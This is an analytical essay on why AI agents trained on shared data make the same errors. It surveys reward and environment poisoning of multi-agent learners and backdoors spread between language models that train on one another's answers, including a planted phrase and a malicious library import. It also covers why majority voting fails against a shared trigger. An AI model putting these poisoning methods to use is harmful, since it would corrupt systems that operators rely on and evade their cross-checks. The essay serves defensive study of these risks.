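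An attacker who used a single-agent method on each learner separately would ignore the other learner's action. Learner 1 then seems to receive either 3 or 1 for action 1, and either 2 or 0 for action 2. Which action has the better average depends on how often each combination occurs. Suppose that in 2,000 rounds each of the two mismatched combinations occurred 900 times and each of the matched ones 100 times. Action 1 then averages (100 × 3 + 900 × 1) / 1,000 = 1.2 for each learner, and action 2 averages 1.8. To put action 1 ahead by 0.1, the attacker has to shift the difference between the averages by 0.7, which means changing the rewards by a total of 700 for each learner, or 1,400 for both.

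If all four combinations were equally common, action 1 would average 2 and action 2 would average 1, so the separate attack would also require no changes to the data. Wu and colleagues' claim that separate attacks must be suboptimal is therefore too strong in general. Their game does show that an attacker can save effort by accounting for how the learners' rewards depend on one another.

A harmful target requires a larger total change to the rewards. To make both learners play action 2, which actually earns them nothing, the attacker must reverse a one-point difference in four comparisons, two for each learner. With 500 records of each combination and a margin of 0.1, the total change is 4 × 500 × 1.1 = 2,200 points if the learners simply trust the averages. The dataset contains 4,000 rewards, so the average change is 0.55 per reward, in a game whose rewards run from 0 to 3. Anyone who compared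 the rewards with an untouched copy would see the difference.

Larger groups appear much more expensive to attack. For the costliest kind of dataset that Wu and colleagues constructed, the total is at least

N · H · S · n · Aⁿ⁻¹ · (2b + 2u + ι)

for n learners with A actions each, S states and H steps, where N is the number of records of each joint action in each state and step, and u is the learners' uncertainty about an average reward. With two actions, n · Aⁿ⁻¹ rises from 4 for two learners to 5,120 for ten. But the dataset also grows, because it must cover Aⁿ joint actions and hold n rewards for each. Dividing the cost by the number of rewards gives (2b + 2u + ι)/A, which doesn't depend on the number of learners. The attacker has to change more data in total, but not by more per reward.

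The data's coverage of joint actions is probably a bigger obstacle for the attacker. Ten learners with two actions each have 1,024 joint actions, and a log of agents that mostly behave sensibly may well lack some of them. Wu and colleagues prove that if even one is missing, the attacker cannot guarantee success against every learner, though the attack may still work on some.

Subtler tampering has transferred less well between agents. In *Execute Order 66*, Foley, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) made barely visible changes to the screen images from which agents learned to play Atari games, without altering the rewards. With 5% of the data altered, agents playing *Breakout* assigned a probability of over 97% to the attacker's chosen move when a watermark appeared on the screen. However, the attacker needed access to the agent's weights. In an initial test on *Breakout*, alterations computed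 for one agent failed on another even when they covered all of the second agent's training data.

These attacks are several years old, but the survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and the literature review in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) still cite Wu and colleagues on poisoning the rewards of several learners at once.

### Attacks that leave the records true

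An attacker can also cause a shared error by changing the environment that produces the experience, without falsifying any records. Bector, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Poisoning the Well* on groups of agents learning to find the shortest path across a grid. The difference in height between neighbouring cells affected where a move was likely to lead. The attacker, also a reinforcement learning agent, could raise or lower cells 15 times while the group trained. It tried to make every agent follow a path that was not the best one on the original terrain, while changing the terrain as little as possible.

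Some groups of agents trained without contact, in separate copies of the terrain. In other groups, the agents shared the terrain and learned either only from one another or both from one another and individually. Bector and colleagues measured the extent to which agents ranked the attacker's chosen moves first along the target path, with 1 as a perfect score. For agents without contact, attack strategies developed on groups of three scored 1.0 on groups of 10 and 20. When the attacker practised on groups of the same size as those it attacked, the final score was above 0.9 for agents that learned only from one another, in groups of up to five, and roughly 0.8 or more for agents that learned in both ways, in groups of up to 20.

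Ranking a chosen move first is a fairly weak form of obedience, since the agents without contact gave those moves only about half of their probability. Still, differences between the agents in a group did little to protect them. In groups without contact, strategies developed on one agent even did worse than those developed on two or three.

The attacker did not see the agents' weights during the attack, but it had to observe the terrain and each agent's latest move in every cell, keep changing the environment during training, and practise on similar groups beforehand. Someone who can only add records to a dataset can't do any of these things. The experiments did not include groups with different kinds of agents, so they don't show whether more variety would have helped.

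An attacker might instead control one agent whose behaviour shapes the data another agent learns from. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example. A learner earns 1 if it matches the other agent's choice of a or b, and a smaller reward r if it abstains. An attacker who wants it to abstain can make the other agent choose at random, so that trying to match earns only 0.5 on average. This works only if r is greater than 0.5, whereas an attacker who could edit rewards would raise r above 1. Mohammadi and colleagues prove that even deciding whether such an attack is possible is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known for all cases. Every record the attack produces is accurate, so comparing the dataset with the original logs would not reveal the attack.

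### Attacking agents while they learn

Wu and colleagues' attacker edits a finished dataset once, whereas the attacker in *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2023) sits between the agents and their environment during training and can alter rewards or replace actions. These changes add up over training, so an efficient attacker must leave the agents alone once they behave as intended. Liu and Lai proved that in some games no attacker can succeed efficiently by changing only rewards or only actions, even with complete knowledge of the environment. The proof for rewards assumes that the average altered rewards stay within the normal range.

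Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and an attacker wants a learner to take a target action that gives it 0.1 now and another 0.1 in the next state. A different action leads to a state where the learner gets 0.9. The attacker can cut the immediate reward for that action to 0, but 0.9 is still more than 0.2. The attacker could also lower the reward in the later state, but if obedient agents regularly reach that state by other routes, it would have to keep changing rewards there indefinitely. Replacing actions alone can fail when the target action is already the worst one for some learner, because the attacker has no worse action to substitute when that learner disobeys.

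The attacker can solve this problem by using both methods. Whenever a learner deviates from the target policy, the attacker substitutes the target action and sets the reward to 0. In the example, deviating now brings 0 and then 0.1, while following the policy brings 0.2. Liu and Lai show that if any learners' regret (their shortfall against the best fixed policy in hindsight) grows more slowly than the number of steps, the share of steps the attacker must alter shrinks towards zero. The attacker needs a target policy but no prior knowledge of the environment or the learners' algorithms.

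Changing only the rewards can be enough to attack a finished dataset, because the attacker has to change the data only once and can raise the rewards for the target action as well as lower the others. Wu and colleagues' method can make agents learn any target policy this way if the dataset has enough records of every joint action. In this respect, stored experience is easier to attack than live training.

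### Why tolerance for corrupted agents is not enough

Engineers have long designed distributed systems to work when some participants fail or send false information. A participant that may send anything is called Byzantine, and Byzantine-robust learning limits the damage that a bounded share of such agents can do. A simple robust rule is to take the median of the proposed changes. If five agents propose changing a weight by 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 50 and −40, the mean is 2.6 but the median is 1.0.

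*Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence* (Jordan, Grötschla and colleagues, 2024) develops more elaborate rules for agents that train separately and exchange policy updates but not raw experience. Its methods tolerate corruption of fewer than half the agents if a trusted server combines the updates, and fewer than a quarter if the agents have to agree among themselves. The guarantee holds even if the corrupted agents collude and know everything about the honest ones.

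The bound applies to the share of corrupted agents, and the guarantee assumes that the honest agents' updates scatter around the right value. A poisoned common pool violates that assumption. If four of the five agents learned from false rewards, they could follow every rule and still propose 2.9, 3.0, 3.0 and 3.1 when the right change is 1.0. The median would be 3.0, and the one agent with clean data would look faulty. An attacker who alters a small part of the pool can therefore corrupt every agent that uses it, and the share of corrupted agents then exceeds any bound below one half.

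Adding agents doesn't correct an error they all share, because averaging removes only their random errors. Agents that exchange no data are also vulnerable if someone alters the environment they all train in, as Bector and colleagues did. Splitting a shared pool of data so that each record reaches only a few agents can restore a meaningful bound.

### Language models that train on one another's answers

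Attackers can also exploit groups of language models that share raw answers. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) studied models that answer questions, exchange the answers and train on all of them. Each model checks the answers itself, so the attacker can't falsify the rewards. But the check covers only the format and the final result, not the rest of the text.

For each question, training gives every answer an advantage, (r − μ)/σ, where r is the answer's reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for all answers to that question. Suppose six of twelve answers are correct and receive a reward of 1, while the others receive 0. Both μ and σ are then 0.5, so correct answers have an advantage of 1 and wrong ones −1. Training makes every word of an answer with a positive advantage more likely. If three of the correct answers come from the attacker and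 contain an irrelevant phrase, training reinforces the phrase along with the sound reasoning around it. This resembles a clean-label poison, since the rewards are accurate and the final answers are right.

Blagoev and colleagues ran most of their tests with three honest models and one malicious one, which supplied a quarter of the answers. The honest models had 1.5 billion parameters. Within about 40 training rounds, almost all of their answers to mathematics questions contained the planted phrase "All hail to the thief". In a second attack, about 90% of the relevant calculations with two twos gave 5. In a third, more than half of the honest models' programs imported a software library that the attacker had chosen and could later fill with malicious code.

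With a rate near 100% in the phrase attack, nearly all of the honest models must have shown the planted behaviour at the same time. The experiments on image and language models did not measure how often models failed together. But the honest models in the phrase attack were all of one type and trained on the same answers, so the result doesn't show how often a more varied group would fail together.

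The researchers also tried two defences. The one that needs less computation rejects an answer if any of its words falls outside the 50 that the receiving model ranks as most likely at that point. It stopped the planted phrase and the library import, but not the false arithmetic, probably because "5" is a plausible enough continuation of "2 + 2 =". It also works only when all the models are the same, since a word that is unlikely under the receiving model may be a reasonable choice for a different one.

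The other defence uses a separate language model as a judge, which also suits mixed groups. It prevented the phrase and import attacks, and the honest models eventually unlearned the false arithmetic. Neither defence stopped an attack that taught models to write needlessly long answers. The judge also rejected about a quarter of the correct, honest solutions in a separate test. A larger judge was worse at spotting the planted phrase, accepting 37% of the answers that contained it, compared with under 4% for the smaller one.

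## How often do agents make the same mistakes when nobody has tampered with the data?

Agents that train on the same data can fail together even if nobody has altered it. Tian, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *An Outlook on the Opportunities and Challenges of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, tested this by varying how much training data a group of small classifiers shared. They used Covtype, a standard dataset for predicting the type of forest on a patch of land from measurements such as elevation. Each classifier trained on 100 examples, and the overlap between training sets ranged from none to complete. Groups of 5, 7, 11 or 15 classifiers then voted on new examples.

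When the classifiers shared no training examples, larger groups voted more accurately. At 80% overlap, adding classifiers helped much less or stopped helping. When all the classifiers had the same examples, a vote was no more accurate than a single classifier, however large the group was.

However, increasing the overlap in this experiment also reduced the number of different examples the group learned from. Fifteen classifiers with separate data learn from 1,500 different examples in total, compared with 380 at 80% overlap (80 shared examples and 20 more for each classifier) and 100 at complete overlap. The vote may do worse partly because the group has less information, so the result doesn't show how much of the loss comes from coinciding errors. A fairer test would compare each group with one classifier trained on all of that group's examples.

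Training sets of 100 examples probably also exaggerate the benefit of separate data. Much of what a classifier learns from such a small sample is due to chance and would differ in another sample. Two classifiers each trained on a million examples from the same source would probably learn nearly the same thing, even if they shared no examples.

Tian and colleagues treated overlap in the data as a stand-in for overlap in the errors. The usual way to measure the errors themselves is the error correlation, written ρ. If two agents are wrong on shares p₁ and p₂ of the inputs, and both are wrong on a share p₁₂, then

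ρ = (p₁₂ − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

A correlation ρ of 0 means the agents' errors have no linear association, and 1 means the agents err on exactly the same inputs. For example, two agents that are each wrong on 20% of inputs would both be wrong on 4% if their errors were independent. If they are both wrong on 12%, ρ is (0.12 − 0.04)/0.16, or 0.5.

### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

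*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 language models. Most of the data came from two public leaderboards that record each model's answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. On Helm, which covered 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would have produced 33%. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, which covered 349 models and had up to ten options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

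Models can agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. People who had never met would also tend to choose the same ones. The differences between pairs of models are therefore more informative than the average. After adjusting for accuracy and other traits, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company on the Hugging Face leaderboard agreed on wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, and two models with the same basic architecture about 8 points more often. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Some pairs were almost identical for no known reason. For example, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

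Kim and colleagues counted only questions on which both models were wrong. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure that covers every question and adjusts for accuracy, since two very accurate models agree most of the time simply because both are right. They call it CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

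Here c_obs is the observed agreement, averaged over all questions. For each question, it is the probability that the two models would give the same answer if each drew one at random according to the probabilities it assigns to the options. The expected agreement, c_exp, is what two unrelated models with the same accuracies as these two would reach if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more than such a pair, and 1 means complete agreement.

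The two agents that are each wrong on 20% of inputs and both wrong on 12% are both right on 72%. Suppose the inputs are questions with four options, and the agents give the same wrong answer on 8% of them. The observed agreement is then 80%, the expected agreement is 0.8² + 0.2²/3, or about 65%, and κ is 0.42. If the agents never chose the same wrong answer, κ would fall to 0.19, but ρ would still be 0.5. This difference matters when agents vote, because different wrong answers split the vote.

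Goel and colleagues found that leading models' mistakes grew more similar as the models became more capable, which agrees with Kim and colleagues' findings. Both groups see this as a danger for systems in which models check one another. But the trend doesn't necessarily mean that the models are becoming more alike.

Suppose 5% of the questions in a test are faulty, so that every model gives the same answer to them and is marked wrong, and that errors on the other questions are independent. If two models each miss 30% of the sound questions, ρ is about 0.10, and they choose the same wrong answer on 58% of the questions that both miss. If they improve until they miss only 5% of the sound questions, ρ rises to 0.49 and the agreement to 97%, because they make far fewer independent errors but still miss every faulty question. Real tests also contain sound but very hard questions, which have a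 similar effect.

### Programs written from one specification

Software engineers faced this problem before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system runs all the versions and follows the majority. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a Pascal program, without communicating, that decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests before they ran it on a million random inputs. The programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The same team later traced most of the coinciding failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in geometric calculations.

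Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of agent software, language model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 tests and were then run on the million random inputs, and 27 of those 48 never failed.

At least two programs failed together on 429 of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, we would expect 115 such coincidences. This comparison understates the overlap, because one very poor program failed 10,469 times and accounts for about 85 of the 115 expected coincidences. Among the 17 programs written in Rust, Ron and colleagues counted 419 coincidences, compared with 5 expected under independence.

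Many of the programs had exactly the same fault. In 121 of the 210 pairs where both programs failed at least once, the two failed on identical inputs. The share was 65% for pairs from the same agent software and 55% for pairs from different software, so using different software made only a modest difference.

Most of these failures came from two rules in the specification that test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle through all three points. When the points lie almost in a line, that circle is far larger than the smallest one that contains them. Two other rules failed because the specification leaves open how to measure an angle, and the possible methods can give different results once the program allows for rounding. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That fits the angle errors, but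 the circle errors look more like many agents getting a hard geometry problem wrong.

Voting still helped when Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 groups of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a vote. Much of this improvement came from outvoting one very poor program; without it, the average for single programs is 173. The share with no failures rose less, from 56% of single programs to 68% of groups. When at least two of the three programs had the circle mistake, the vote could fail on all 419 inputs. If three programs each failed that often but independently, a majority would be wrong about once in two million tests.

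Using only OpenAI's Codex would have worked better than voting, since none of its 11 programs ever failed. But nobody could have identified Codex as the better agent from the 200 initial tests, because all 48 programs had passed them.

### What changes when the second agent uses a different model

Kim and colleagues compared existing models, so models from one company differed from the rest in many ways. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, changed the model while keeping the rest of the system the same. They registered their hypotheses in advance and used fixed rules, not another model, to decide whether an agent had failed. In the main experiment, one agent handed its work to another in each of 18,000 tasks. The pair ran two copies of one Mistral model, two different Mistral models, or models from different companies.

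| Models in the pair | Failure rates of the two agents | Both failed, among tasks where either did | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39% and 37% | 90% | about 780 |
| Different models, same company | 39% and 51% | 74% | about 130 |
| Different companies | 38% and 37% | 79% | about 110 |

The odds ratio divides the odds that one agent fails when the other has failed by the odds that it fails when the other has succeeded, so a value of 1 means no association. The two copies both failed on 36% of all tasks, compared with 15% if their errors had been independent, which gives a ρ of 0.92. Using a different model reduced the association substantially, but choosing one from a different company made no further reliable difference, since the gap in odds ratios between the two pairings was within the range of chance. The figure of 74% is lower than 79% only because the smaller Mistral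 model often failed by itself, and the odds ratio is not affected by such differences in failure rates.

Because one agent received the other's work, some errors may have spread from the first to the second. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore ran two more set-ups in which the agents worked separately, and using a different model again reduced the association. In one of these set-ups, two agents kept the same model in every condition as a control, and the association between them did not change. The least associated pair in any set-up still had an odds ratio of about 18. The experiment shows that sharing a model makes agents fail together more often, but it does not explain the association between different models, which all faced the same tasks.

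Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, tried to measure how much of the overlap in errors comes from hard cases. They used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give one another hints. Each player secretly followed one of two conventions for reading hints. Language models read a record of the first two rounds of 250 games and inferred which convention each player used. The researchers then counted how often three copies of a model all got the same player's convention wrong.

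Better models made far fewer mistakes, but their copies still tended to be wrong on the same cases. For players who had received a hint, the error rate fell from 32% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini to 11% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The chance that all three copies were wrong fell only from 16% to 9%. If their errors had been independent, it would have fallen from 3.4% to 0.15%. For players who had received no hint, the models had no evidence to use, and most answers named the convention listed first in the instructions. The copies share this error because of the prompt's wording and a common tendency to pick the first option, regardless of how hard the case is.

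Beaumaster and Schrater fitted a statistical model that assigns each player a difficulty and each language model an accuracy. These two factors alone predicted joint errors 4 to 11 times as often as if errors were independent, which accounts for most of the overlap. Copies of Opus 5.5 failed together 1.66 times as often as the statistical model predicted. Neither copies of GPT-5.4-mini nor a team of four different Claude models showed such an excess.

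But "difficulty" here means difficulty for the study's five models, four of which came from one company. If all five had learned the same misconception from the same web pages, the analysis would count the affected cases as hard. The result separates errors that only one model makes from errors that several make, but it can't show why those errors are shared.

### Estimates of unknown quantities

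When agents estimate a number, one that guesses too high can balance one that guesses too low. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) tested this in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* with Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities such as the amount of coffee people drink at a conference. They collected 2.51 million answers to 529 questions from 15 open models and measured the errors in powers of ten.

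Each answer's error has two parts: the model's average error on that question and a remainder that varies between attempts. Averaging many attempts removes only the remainder. In the typical model, differences in average error between questions made up 91% of the variance, so a team of 30 copies had an error only 1.7% smaller than a single agent's. If the attempts had been unbiased on each question, the team's error would have been 74 to 79% smaller.

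The effective number of agents is the number of independent agents that would give the same benefit from averaging as the correlated agents. Thirty copies of one model had an effective number of 1.1. The errors of different models had an average correlation of 0.59. At that correlation, even 30 different models would be equivalent to only 1.65 independent ones. Fortuna and Bertalanič could not detect greater similarity between models of the same family than between other models, but Kim and colleagues, with a much larger sample, found greater similarity between models that shared a company or architecture.

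On a given question, whether one copy guessed above or below the model's average did not help predict another copy's guess. The correlation appears only across questions, because the copies are all far off on some and close on others. An error correlation therefore depends on the questions as well as the agents, so an operator can't assume that a value measured on trivia applies to contract review.

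All 15 models also tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, but this explained only about a sixth of the typical model's question-level error. Faulty reference answers explained little of the models' shared error. Fortuna and Bertalanič conclude that similar training text, the questions themselves and mistakes in the reference answers could all produce correlated errors. The models had at most 72 billion parameters and answered without extended reasoning, so the figures may differ for the strongest current systems.

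### Attacks that work on many models

Models can also share weaknesses that never appear on ordinary inputs. An adversarial attack makes a small change to an input that causes a model to fail. Unlike poisoning, it leaves the training data unchanged, but one altered input may work against many models. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) measures this shared weakness as the smallest number of attack inputs needed to break a given share of a group of models, divided by the size of the group. For a group of ten classifiers, the score for breaking 80% of them is 0.1 if one altered image fools eight, and 0.8 if each of the eight needs its own image.

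The first test of the measure used networks that recognise handwritten digits. Networks that differed only in their starting weights were easier to break together than a group with varied designs and training. The researchers then took 20 networks from the varied group and trained them further on 240,000 images labelled by a single teacher network. Training on another model's outputs is called distillation. After this training, an attacker needed far fewer different inputs to break 85% of the group, although each individual network was about as easy to break as before.

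Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues report a similar effect in language models. Groups of models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 or Claude Opus scored lower than the groups of models they derived from. Many developers train their models on the output of a few leading systems, so distillation may be a common way for separate models to acquire the same weaknesses. An operator who tests each agent separately would miss the change.

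The experiment with digits comes closer than most of this research to showing that shared data causes shared weaknesses, because it compares the same networks before and after they trained on shared data. However, the networks shared both the images and the teacher's labels. Labelling the same images correctly, or giving each network a different teacher, would show which mattered. The scores for language models depend on how well the researchers' search finds attacks. If the search misses an efficient attack, a group looks more varied than it is.

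### Do shared errors show that agents learned from shared data?

Some measures make errors look related even when the agents have nothing in common. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions that had already been settled. He defined a model's error as its forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77 across the pairs, and Spiro concluded that the three worked almost like a single forecaster.

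The models in Spiro's study may well have had similar biases, but the error correlation of 0.77 is not evidence of it, because each pair of errors contains the same outcome. Two forecasters who know nothing could each pick numbers at random, independently, around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. If half the outcomes are yes, their errors would have a correlation of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04), or 0.86, even though they share no data or method. This happens because both forecasts are too low when the outcome is yes and too high when it is no.

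Measures that avoid this problem still mix several causes. One is task difficulty, which can produce shared errors without shared training data. When some questions are harder than others, agents err together more often than independence predicts, just as they do when some targets are easier to poison. The same is true of people. In a public dataset of 10,000 small photographs labelled by 2,571 people, Beaumaster and Schrater found that three people were all wrong about the same photograph 39 times as often as independence would predict. Decades before anyone trained a model on web data, Knight and Leveson's students also made geometric mistakes together.

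Architecture and later training are harder to rule out as causes. Two open models with the same architecture may both be built from one base model and so share its training data. The 8-point effect that Kim and colleagues found for architecture could therefore be partly an effect of data. Spiro also names similar tuning to human preferences as a possible cause. In the experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues, changing the model changed the architecture, training data and later training at once.

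The Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, is a rare case in which people were randomly assigned to different training. Beaumaster and Schrater analyzed its records and found that forecasters with the same training made no more errors in common than those with different training, after adjusting for question difficulty and individual accuracy. This suggests that learning the same method need not produce the same errors. Pairs of teammates, who could see one another's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as pairs from different teams. These results are weak evidence about language models, because a forecaster brings a lifetime of separate experience to a short course, while a model gets nearly all its knowledge from its training data.

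Only the Covtype experiment directly varied the amount of shared data, but it used tiny classifiers and the total amount of data also changed. The experiments with poisoned datasets show that shared examples can teach several models the same error, but they don't measure how many ordinary errors arise that way. For language models, these measurements establish only that errors coincide strongly between copies of the same model, and usually less strongly but still substantially between different models.

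An operator can count joint failures on the system's own tasks without knowing their cause, but needs to know the cause to choose a remedy. If three contract reviewers all misread a clause because the instructions are ambiguous, retraining them on separate data won't fix the error, but rewriting the instructions may. To check, the operator can give the same contracts and instructions to a few lawyers who work separately. If the lawyers make the same mistake, the contracts or instructions are probably at fault. If only the agents make it, the cause is more likely something they share, such as their data, design or tuning.

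## What do shared errors do to voting and cross-checking?

A majority vote can be far more reliable than any single voter. The Marquis de Condorcet proved this in 1785 for an odd number of voters choosing between two answers, one of them right. The proof assumes that voters err independently and that each has the same chance of being right, above one half. Under these conditions, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right, and this probability approaches 1 as the group grows (*Bridging Dependence*, 2026).

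If each of n agents errs with probability p, the majority is wrong with probability

P = Σ C(n,k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where the sum runs over every k above n/2, and C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose which k agents err. Suppose the three contract reviewers each err on 5% of contracts. The vote fails if two or three of them are wrong, which has probability 3(0.05)²(0.95) + (0.05)³, or 0.725%. With five reviewers it fails 0.12% of the time, and with eleven about 6 times in a million.

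Hoeffding's bound is a simpler formula that the failure rate can never exceed:

P ≤ exp(−2n(½ − p)²)

Hoeffding's bound shows that the failure rate falls exponentially as agents are added, but the bound is often far above the true rate, which is 1.2% for the eleven reviewers. *Odds Law* (2026), a mathematical paper on how systems combine unreliable parts, calculates that agents with 55% accuracy need about 1,400 votes to cut the failure rate to one in a thousand. That figure comes from the bound, and the exact formula requires only about 950.

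Both formulas multiply the agents' individual probabilities together, which is valid only if their errors are independent.

### How correlation limits the value of more agents

Suppose each agent's error has variance σ² and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of a sum is the total of all the variances and covariances. Here there are n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Averaging divides the sum by n, and so divides its variance by n²:

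Var(average) = σ² [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

If ρ is 0, the variance is σ²/n and shrinks towards zero as the group grows. If ρ is positive, the variance never falls below ρσ². Setting this variance equal to σ²/n_eff gives the effective number of agents:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Eleven agents whose errors have a pairwise correlation (ρ) of 0.5 count as 11/6, or about 1.8, independent agents. As the group grows, this effective number approaches 1/ρ, so at this correlation no group counts as more than two independent agents.

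In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula to nine language models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more models with the same correlation could raise that number to only about 2.6. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items and the best single model on 71.8%. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%.

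The nine models all gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 items, and that answer was wrong on 9.1% of those. Equally accurate judges who erred independently would almost never all be wrong together. However, Kohli took the majority opinion of 100 people as the right answer, and people often disagreed about these items, so some of the models' errors may be defensible readings.

Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, also found only a small gain from voting when three models settled 1,189 questions about past events. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, and a vote weighted by confidence was only one percentage point more accurate than the best model. Some of the correlation may come from giving all three models the same search results.

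### Why one correlation can hide different risks

The effective number describes the variance of an average, but a vote's failure rate also depends on which errors occur together. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) estimates a vote's accuracy using only the effective number and the agents' individual accuracy, assuming the number of correct votes follows a bell curve. Two hypothetical groups show what this estimate can miss.

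In both groups, each agent errs on 5% of inputs and ρ is about 0.19. In the poisoned group, all the agents err together on 1% of inputs, and each errs independently on about 4% of the others. In the hard-case group, about 7% of inputs are hard. Each agent independently has a 40% chance of getting a hard input wrong and a 2.4% chance of getting any other input wrong.

| Agents voting | Estimate from effective number | Poisoned group fails | Hard-case group fails |
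|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.12% | 1.5% | 2.6% |
| 11 | 0.003% | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| 101 | 0.0002% | 1.0% | 0.14% |

With three agents, the hard cases cause more failures than the poison. Adding agents eventually fixes the hard cases, because most agents get each one right, but not the poisoned inputs, which every agent gets wrong. According to a theorem in *Odds Law* that covers both groups, the failure rate of the vote approaches the share of inputs on which each agent is more likely to be wrong than right as the number of agents grows. The estimate from the effective number is far too low for both groups and doesn't distinguish between them.

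### A trigger that fools every agent

A backdoor that every agent learned from a common pool is a common cause of this kind. Suppose again that each of three reviewers errs independently on 5% of ordinary contracts, so that their vote fails on 0.725% of them. If 1% of all contracts contain a trigger that fools all three, the vote fails with probability

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00725 = 0.0172

or about 1.7%. With eleven reviewers the rate is just over 1%, and no number of reviewers can bring it below 1%. Making each reviewer more accurate on ordinary contracts doesn't help either, because the remaining failures all come from the trigger.

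### When the poison takes hold in only some agents

Poison rarely affects every model trained on it, and the transfer rates in experiments on images and language models ranged from almost nothing to nearly 100%. Write s for the transfer rate, and suppose that the poison takes hold in each agent independently and that agents without the backdoor answer correctly. On an input with the trigger, a vote of three then fails with probability

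3s²(1 − s) + s³

If three agents each acquire a backdoor independently at a transfer rate of 0.7, the chance that at least two of them have it is 78%, so a majority vote is more likely to fail than a single agent. At a rate of 0.4, the chance is 35%, slightly better than a single agent. With eleven agents, the chances of a corrupted majority are 92% and 25%. Majority voting therefore makes a planted error more likely to succeed when the transfer rate is above one half and less likely when it is below. This follows from Condorcet's theorem, which implies that if each agent is more likely than not to have the backdoor, a large group will almost certainly contain a corrupted majority.

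If agents without the backdoor still err 5% of the time, the threshold for amplification falls slightly, to a transfer rate of about 47%.

The calculation also assumes that agents acquire the backdoor independently. Copies of one trained model break this assumption, since they all have the backdoor or all lack it. At a transfer rate of 0.4, a vote among them fails 40% of the time, whether there are three copies or eleven. With three separately trained agents, the same transfer rate could produce a failure rate anywhere from 10% to 60%, depending on how often they acquire the backdoor together. Developers who use the same training settings may well get the same result.

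With a partial transfer, whether an attacker gains from repeated attempts depends on whether chance acts during training or on each input. If chance acts during training, a system either has a corrupted majority or doesn't, and repeating the attack achieves little. If each agent instead has a backdoor that works only 40% of the time, with a fresh chance on every input, a vote of three fails on about 35% of attempts, and an attacker who submits ten bad contracts has a 99% chance of getting at least one through.

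The operator could also change the voting rule to require approval from all three reviewers. A planted approval then succeeds with probability s³, which is 34% at a transfer rate of 0.7 and 6% at 0.4. But if each reviewer wrongly refers 5% of sound contracts to a lawyer, the lawyer receives 14% of sound contracts instead of 0.7%. The stricter rule also helps an attacker who wants to block a rival's contract, since one corrupted reviewer is enough. The chance that at least one is corrupted is 97% at a transfer rate of 0.7 and 78% at 0.4.

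### Why tests on clean data miss the danger

An operator who measures a low ρ on test inputs can reasonably rely on the vote for ordinary errors, but learns almost nothing about a rare trigger.

Suppose two agents err independently on ordinary inputs with probability p, and both fail on a small share q of inputs that contain the trigger. The covariance of their errors is then about q(1 − p)². Dividing by the variance, p(1 − p), gives a correlation of about

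ρ ≈ q(1 − p)/p

With an error rate of 5% and a trigger in one input per million, the trigger's effect on the correlation is 0.000019. A correlation measured on N inputs has a random error of roughly 1/√N when the true value is near zero, so the operator would need to test about 3 billion inputs before the trigger's effect was as large as the random error. A more realistic test of 10,000 ordinary inputs has only a 1% chance of containing the trigger.

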